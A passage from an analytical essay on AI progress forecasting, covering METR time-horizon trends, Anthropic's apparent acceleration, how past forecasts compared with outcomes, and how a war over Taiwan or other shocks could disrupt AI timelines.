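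If that were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

Those longer horizons are uncertain because METR has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts had overestimated how long the long tasks take by enough to double the measured horizon for Opus 4.5, the true doubling time over those nine months would be 6.3 months, close to the original seven. But Epoch AI's general and mathematics indexes also accelerated, and they don't use human times, so bad timings alone probably don't explain the acceleration.

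ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertain timings, failed human attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope.

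The small number of tasks is another weakness. According to *how to game the metr plot*, only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally.

In January 2026, a METR researcher who worked on the original study published a list of its limits. The researcher wrote that error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of another. The researcher still stands by the long-run slope, which depends on horizons spanning several orders of magnitude.

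### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. METR put the 50 percent horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the result to its chart in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending METR's three trends by two months from that estimate gives horizons of about 15, 17 and 19 hours, which all fit the Mythos result. A horizon of 50 hours would also fit, though it would have been an enormous jump. To locate the point where a system succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails, and it had nearly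 run out of them.

Anthropic's own version of the ECI has no such ceiling, and Mythos Preview did stand out on it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the site Forecasting AI Futures, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161.

 

At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, those eight points would have taken six months. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of about four months, while even its smaller discontinuities require ten years.

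The change of slope depends on where the new line begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports both of Anthropic's estimates:

| Start of the new line | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The steeper line is based on a single two-month gap between models. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

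### A second break at Anthropic

Later data support the smaller of those two estimates. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. The main result, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

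The unreleased models continue to rise faster than the old trend, which rules out a one-off jump at Mythos with an unchanged slope, although that would fit the public models alone. But when dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well.

METR believes AI's own contribution to research caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

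*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. It points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed no speed-up until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI coding assistants, which were still weak in 2024.

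A similar dispute followed METR's analysis of how well OpenAI's models predict text, which showed a sudden improvement around March 2026. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. If so, the steep slope may last only until the company has caught up. If AI research assistance is responsible, the slope could keep getting steeper. Capability scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

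### One record, several futures

Even without another break, METR's data don't determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the same results about equally well, using a statistical model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. The table shows when the 50 percent horizon reaches one month and 125 years under each curve.

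| Curve, on a log scale | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three differ by ten months on the earlier date and by two and a half years on the later one. The essay also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date. The essay's intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as exact, as it notes.

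Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was at least as plausible as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve directly to the horizons and found that it grew fastest in June 2025. This kind of S-curve is at half its ceiling when it grows fastest. The best models then had horizons of a little over 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be roughly three and a half hours. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 lies above that, which is strong evidence against this curve.

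Their more elaborate model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning, and predicts that growth will continue until both level off. A series of S-curves can look exponential for years if a new one starts whenever an old one levels off. The model put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026 and agreed closely with METR's exponential until about July, so data from before that summer could hardly be used to test it.

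The newest measurements show no general plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

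### Benchmarks and real work

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. METR had not measured many recent models, so forecasters had estimated those models' horizons from ECI scores. Naam compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

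The best models available on 1 September had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These larger ratios compare each company's models with the best from any company, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer. A horizon of 26.7 hours is also well beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 15 months of progress even at METR's fastest rate. Anthropic would need an implausibly large lead to explain all of it.

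Another objection is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. This could explain some of the gap, but METR's direct measurements also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, and the researcher's list of limits puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A 33- or 41-fold gap between tidy benchmark tasks and office work is therefore not very surprising.

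The objection about impossible tasks is stronger, because a few of them can make an 80 percent horizon much shorter. Suppose that 15 percent of the requests at work are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. A system must then succeed on 94 percent of the possible requests to succeed on 80 percent of all requests. With k = 0.5, as in the earlier example, this makes the 80 percent horizon about seven times shorter, but the 50 percent horizon only 1.6 times shorter. If 20 percent or more of the requests are impossible, no system can have an 80 percent horizon.

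Even on METR's own tasks, estimates at 80 percent success depend heavily on how they are calculated. METR's figure for one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes. The reanalysis with four curves gave 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR's staff replied that their method already comes close to measuring the figure for a randomly chosen task. Another statistician who works with METR got figures about twice as high as METR's.

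Naam's claim about growth matters more for the trend than the size of the gap, because a constant gap between benchmarks and real work would lower the trend line without changing its slope. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended trends predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Anthropic noticed such shifts when it surveyed its own staff. Still, evidence like this could show that the break in benchmarks did not occur in ordinary work.

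A controlled experiment avoids that problem by keeping the work the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task whose result a computer can time, so it is weak evidence about work that depends on judgement.

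The acceleration in programming and mathematics since 2024 holds up despite these objections because it appears in measures with different weaknesses. Anthropic's later acceleration is also probably real, though its size is uncertain and its cause is disputed. There is no comparable evidence of a break across all intellectual work, and METR's result for Mythos Preview is too imprecise to establish a jump even in software. A forecaster could reasonably use the faster slope for tasks that a computer can check, but should not assume it applies to a job made up mostly of other tasks.

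## How forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

Forecasters in early 2025 could see that AI progress had sped up the year before, but they could not tell whether the faster trend would last. Most of their forecasts turned out too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with outcomes over the next 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic overall.

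### Todd's scorecard

Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the panel's second round in August and September 2025. Todd, who writes about the future of AI, joined the panel that August.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
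|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

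Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, but he did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030. His time-horizon forecast of six hours was more accurate and still looked about right in October 2026.

Todd picked these comparisons after seeing the results, so the table is a poor guide to how often forecasters were wrong. They did well on some broader questions. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

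### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. By 2024 mathematicians had solved one. That December, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this difficulty was about 2054.

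In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and proved that a smooth force can drive a fluid to infinite speed in a finite time. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost at $10 million or more and reports that AI-assisted work had solved several of the prize problems by early December. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours checking the whole proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026).

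A forecaster whose median is 2054 can still give 2026 some chance. If the yearly chance were constant, that forecaster would give about 4 percent to the first 21 months. The LEAP panel later answered an easier version of the question, which also counted substantial help from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81 percent chance by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30 percent. With a constant yearly chance, those figures imply about 10 and 2 percent for the first year. Most experts presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so their first-year figures were probably lower. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027.

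Bad luck could explain why one event happened after being given a 4 percent chance, but it is hard to see how it explains why several such problems were solved within three months, along with what Todd describes as hundreds of other important open problems.

The survey's methods are unlikely to explain the gap between 2026 and 2054. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that most questions go to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so perhaps 80 to 800 people answered this one, which is enough for a rough median. It also says that researchers' answers change with a question's wording and should be treated as rough estimates, but no ordinary wording effect would shift the answer by 28 years.

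A more likely explanation is that nobody had a trend to extend, because AI had solved no Millennium problems until that September. Scores on related tests were climbing fast, but Todd had expected a wide gap between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. OpenAI had also begun training the model that found the proof only eight days earlier, so no published measurement could have included it.

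Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but many people make bold forecasts about AI, and picking out the successful one afterwards is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

### One surprise counted four times

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about threats to humanity and shorter-term developments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that then happened.

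| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. These figures overstate how poorly the forecasts did, because the four results weren't independent and all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If one development had guaranteed all four, the superforecasters' joint probability could have been as high as 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43. The fair figure for the superforecasters is unknown but lies between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43.

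Most of the record on AI has the same problem. The forecasts about FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all concern mathematics, and all of these forecasts were tested during the same few years of fast progress. A forecaster who always guesses high would look very accurate over such a period but might do badly in a slower one.

The same tournament forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

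Across the 38 questions settled so far, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend program. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and trend extrapolation is hardest to beat on such questions. The result supports extending trends by default, but it doesn't show that doing so would have predicted the AI results.

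### A survey that came close

Some forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 well. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
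|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's respondents were unusually interested in rapid AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected this later were about equally accurate, so the belief doesn't explain their accuracy. They also had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the best SWE-bench score to 72 percent.

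The respondents' two largest misses had different causes. On Cybench, some did not extend the existing trend and argued only that the test was hard, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. On revenue, many extrapolated growth of two or three times a year from a figure that was several months old. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the same method would have given too low a forecast even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, at most $19.2 billion.

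In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The survey's median forecast, already public by then, was 40 percent for the end of 2025. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), would have forecast FrontierMath scores much better than extrapolating percentage points, and odds are better suited to a score with a ceiling. Between the opening of the survey and the end of 2025, scores rose by about three percentage points a month. Nine more months at that rate would have given 68 percent in September 2026. The odds grew about 34-fold over the same 13 months, and extending that growth gives a little under 90 percent, close to the actual 94. The calculation has the benefit of hindsight and uses only two data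 points, the first from before o3.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

Errors in the other direction came mainly from people inside the AI industry or close to it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months actually took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks three of their dated forecasts as missed:

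- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 percent of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site selects the most attention-grabbing forecasts and had settled only five by September 2026. Pass-or-fail grading also treats a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

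The best-documented case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, estimated that the forecast quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July, when they had more data, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

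The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error, and they grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the underlying model should have produced.

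Seventy-five percent is a respectable grade for such a detailed scenario, even though it was self-assigned. Its authors had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not. A scenario built on the most likely year should therefore usually run ahead of events, for the same reason that a baseline without disasters usually runs ahead of the mean.

### Between the old trend and the new one

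Todd blames many of his errors on the 2024 break in the trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue or fade, so he often forecast a value about halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

Averaging two plausible trends is a reasonable way to produce one number, but it becomes a mistake if the range around that number leaves out one of the trends. Cotra's forecast for 2026, published on 14 January, shows how that can happen. The best measured time horizon at 50 percent success was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours.

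If the faster growth since 2024 continues through the end of 2026, the time horizon will reach roughly 60 hours on METR's older tasks and roughly 110 on the new ones. Cotra's forecast had moved less than a quarter of the way from the earlier, slower trend to the faster one, measured in doublings, and she had given less than a 20 percent chance to any result above 40 hours. Such results deserved a higher probability, even though the faster trend was not certain to continue.

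Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR's tasks are too short to establish whether the January forecast was too low, so the case against it also relies partly on extrapolation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks people extend trends too timidly. One of his own calculations from August 2026 illustrates the habit. He estimated that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI as without it, a speed-up of 2, and assumed that an AI able to replace them would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part of the speed-up above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings.

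Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the amount AI helped them doubled about every 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not change the doubling time. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. That gives a forecast of May 2028, while 3.5 months gives November 2027. His overall median was still November 2027 because he also weighed other evidence.

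Most of the large underestimates came from giving a recent trend too little weight or, as with Cybench, from not extending one at all. Extrapolation did cause the underestimate of revenue, because the old growth rate was too low. It also caused the error in the part of Cotra's forecast that rested on the trend since 2019. The overestimates have less to do with trends. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise faster than they did, and company leaders were forecasting products that did not yet exist.

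### The November 2026 revision

Extending the newest trend would not have predicted the next surprise. In its November report on Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at under 4 percent.

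Their model already assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so overly cautious extrapolation does not fully explain the gap. The model's settings may have been wrong, or the 1.7 estimate may be too high. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI's own factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6, based on METR's interval. A factor of 1.2 would have been much less surprising.

The group nonetheless moved its forecasts earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

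Three simple extrapolations support the new dates. Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement gives July to September 2027, extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. All three depend heavily on recent data from one company, and the last relies on self-reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

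## War, policy and catastrophe in forecasts of AI

A capability curve records what AI systems could do on past dates. Extending it doesn't account for events that could break the trend, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a law that halts development, or a disaster that AI itself causes. Some forecasters make their forecasts conditional on some of these events not happening. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts to 2027, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much. That assumption doesn't cover a war over Taiwan, which could slow development even if neither side intended it to.

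### How a war over Taiwan would reach AI

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's high-end computer chips, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. By October 2025, its new factory in Arizona had produced an AI chip for Nvidia, but Nvidia still had to ship it to Taiwan for packaging, which connects it to other chips.

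An invasion could stop TSMC's factories without damaging them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, as saying that the factories depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. A blockade or trade sanctions would break that contact. Sabotage, or engineers refusing to work for an occupier, might also stop production.

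AI capability would grow more slowly, because companies could not buy many new chips, but it would not collapse as air travel did in 2020, because existing data centres elsewhere would keep running. Companies have little slack in their chip supply. Electricity was usually the tightest limit on new computing power in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, finds that chip production is becoming the tighter limit. A confidential 2022 study for the US chip industry, which Mickle describes, estimated that many large technology companies had enough chips for several months, and that losing Taiwan's supply would cut American economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent.

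Published estimates of the delay vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another analysis in which world chip production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate concerns TSMC's technical lead, while the longer one assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its suppliers and engineers.

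Even the shorter delay would make a trend forecast badly wrong. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every 131 days and then stopped growing for 20 months, it would end up at about 1/25 of the value the trend predicted. If growth then resumed at the old rate, the result would be a level shift, with the old trend predicting every later value 20 months too early. Assuming a complete stop is too pessimistic, since researchers would keep finding better ways to use the chips they had.

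Technology companies have known about this risk for years and done little about it. Mickle reports that chips made in the United States cost over 25 percent more, and that two presidents failed to move much production with subsidies and threats of tariffs. A McKinsey consultant described the executives' reasoning as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". A company that pays for safer chips loses money every year to rivals that don't, and those rivals will suffer no more than the rest of the industry if the war comes. Forecasters who herd have a similar incentive, because an error does each of them less harm when everyone makes it.

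### How likely the war is

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years | 14% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2025 | 5% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2035 | 40% |
| Manifold, a prediction market, by early 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
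| Manifold, by early 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected the first four forecasts, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives the last two. The periods for the 14 and 5 percent forecasts have ended without a war. That is almost no evidence about whether they were too high, because even a 14 percent chance of war leaves a six in seven chance of peace.

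American officials now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the army to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has delayed its preparations. Officials also think China wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election first. They expect the danger to rise from 2028 if the governing party, which rejects China's claim to the island, wins again.

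Manifold's two figures imply a 19 percent chance of invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens before then, or about 10 percent a year. If the officials are right that the risk before 2028 is close to zero, and the later risk is unchanged, the chance of invasion before 2030 falls from 37 to about 19 percent. That estimate may be too low, because an army that isn't ready in 2027 may invade later instead.

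In *近半全球供應鏈高管示警 中國恐於2030年前對台動武*, 何 (2026) reports a survey of 100 senior supply-chain managers in which nearly half expected China to take military action against Taiwan before 2030. Military action includes steps short of invasion, and the share of managers who expect it is not the same as its probability. In Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), the American diplomat Michael DeSombre argues that investors overestimate the chance of conflict by next year, though a diplomat has reasons to calm markets.

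How much this matters depends on the date of the AI forecast. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027 can nearly ignore the risk if the officials are right. But if the chance of an invasion were 10 percent a year from 2028, the cumulative chance would pass 50 percent in 2034, and a forecast for the mid-2030s that left out an invasion would be assuming the less likely outcome. A rate of 10 percent seems high to hold for so long, but even 5 percent a year would give a 30 percent chance by the end of 2034.

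### Saying what a forecast assumes

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that forecasters can reasonably build models that leave out shocks such as war, but objects that they seldom say so or give a probability for what they omit. It cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention a conflict. *AI 2027* does have China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but only because America has more computing power. A war that begins over sovereignty, an election or Xi's legacy is harder to fit into a story about AI.

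The essay appeared when some of the group expected superintelligence in the 2030s. Moving the forecast to 2027 makes the omission less serious, but it also means the forecast would become less reliable with every year that superintelligence arrived late.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) shows a better approach, which is to trace each shortage through the supply chain. It forecast that even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of AI computing, provided that the war did not escalate dramatically. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, and gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70 percent. But TSMC spent less than 3 percent of its revenue on electricity, and its operating profit was more than half of revenue, so it would have stayed profitable even if electricity prices had risen tenfold. The Gulf also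 supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, but they can outbid most other users.

The forecast has held up so far. Ships were still under attack in the autumn, and measured AI capabilities kept rising quickly. The Iran war raised the cost of making AI chips, whereas a war over Taiwan would remove the factories that make them, so a single base rate for "wars" would poorly predict the delay from either.

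### Multiplying the interruptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They call this transformative AGI, and they tried to quantify every obstacle to it, including war. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
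|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
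| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

For war, they started from the superforecasters' estimate of 14 percent over five years, which at a constant rate becomes 36 percent over 15 years. Their own guess would have been about 30 percent for a war over Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war, but they thought rapid AI progress would give rivals a reason to attack. They settled on a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance that war derails AI, so they put the chance of no derailment at 70 percent.

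The forecasters made rougher guesses about the other interruptions. They put the chance of a depression at 10 percent over 20 years, based on one in about two centuries of American history, and assumed that half of depressions would delay AI past 2043. For a pandemic like the Spanish flu, they used a yearly risk of about 1 percent, which is about nine times the recent rate that Marani and colleagues estimated. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the forecasters' figure would still be about three times the resulting rate. They assumed that most such pandemics would not delay AI past 2043.

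### Do the factors depend on one another?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, and multiplying ten numbers below one nearly always gives a small answer. A commenter on the forum version objected that many of the steps, such as cheaper AI and greater chip production, tend to succeed or fail together, so the joint probability is higher than the product.

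Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already allowed for this. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

even when the events are closely linked. Their 46 percent for chip production assumes a world where the earlier steps have succeeded and demand for chips is enormous. Without that assumption, their estimate would be much lower. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41 percent, which shows that it can produce a large number.

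The formula is right, but people find it hard to estimate truly conditional probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves cite a famous failure. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages, each with a 50 percent chance. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong and should have much better than even odds in the sixth.

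Their own figure for war may have a similar fault. They base it mainly on Taiwan, but they also assume that the world has already expanded chip production massively. Much of the new production would probably be outside Taiwan, so losing Taiwan would do less harm.

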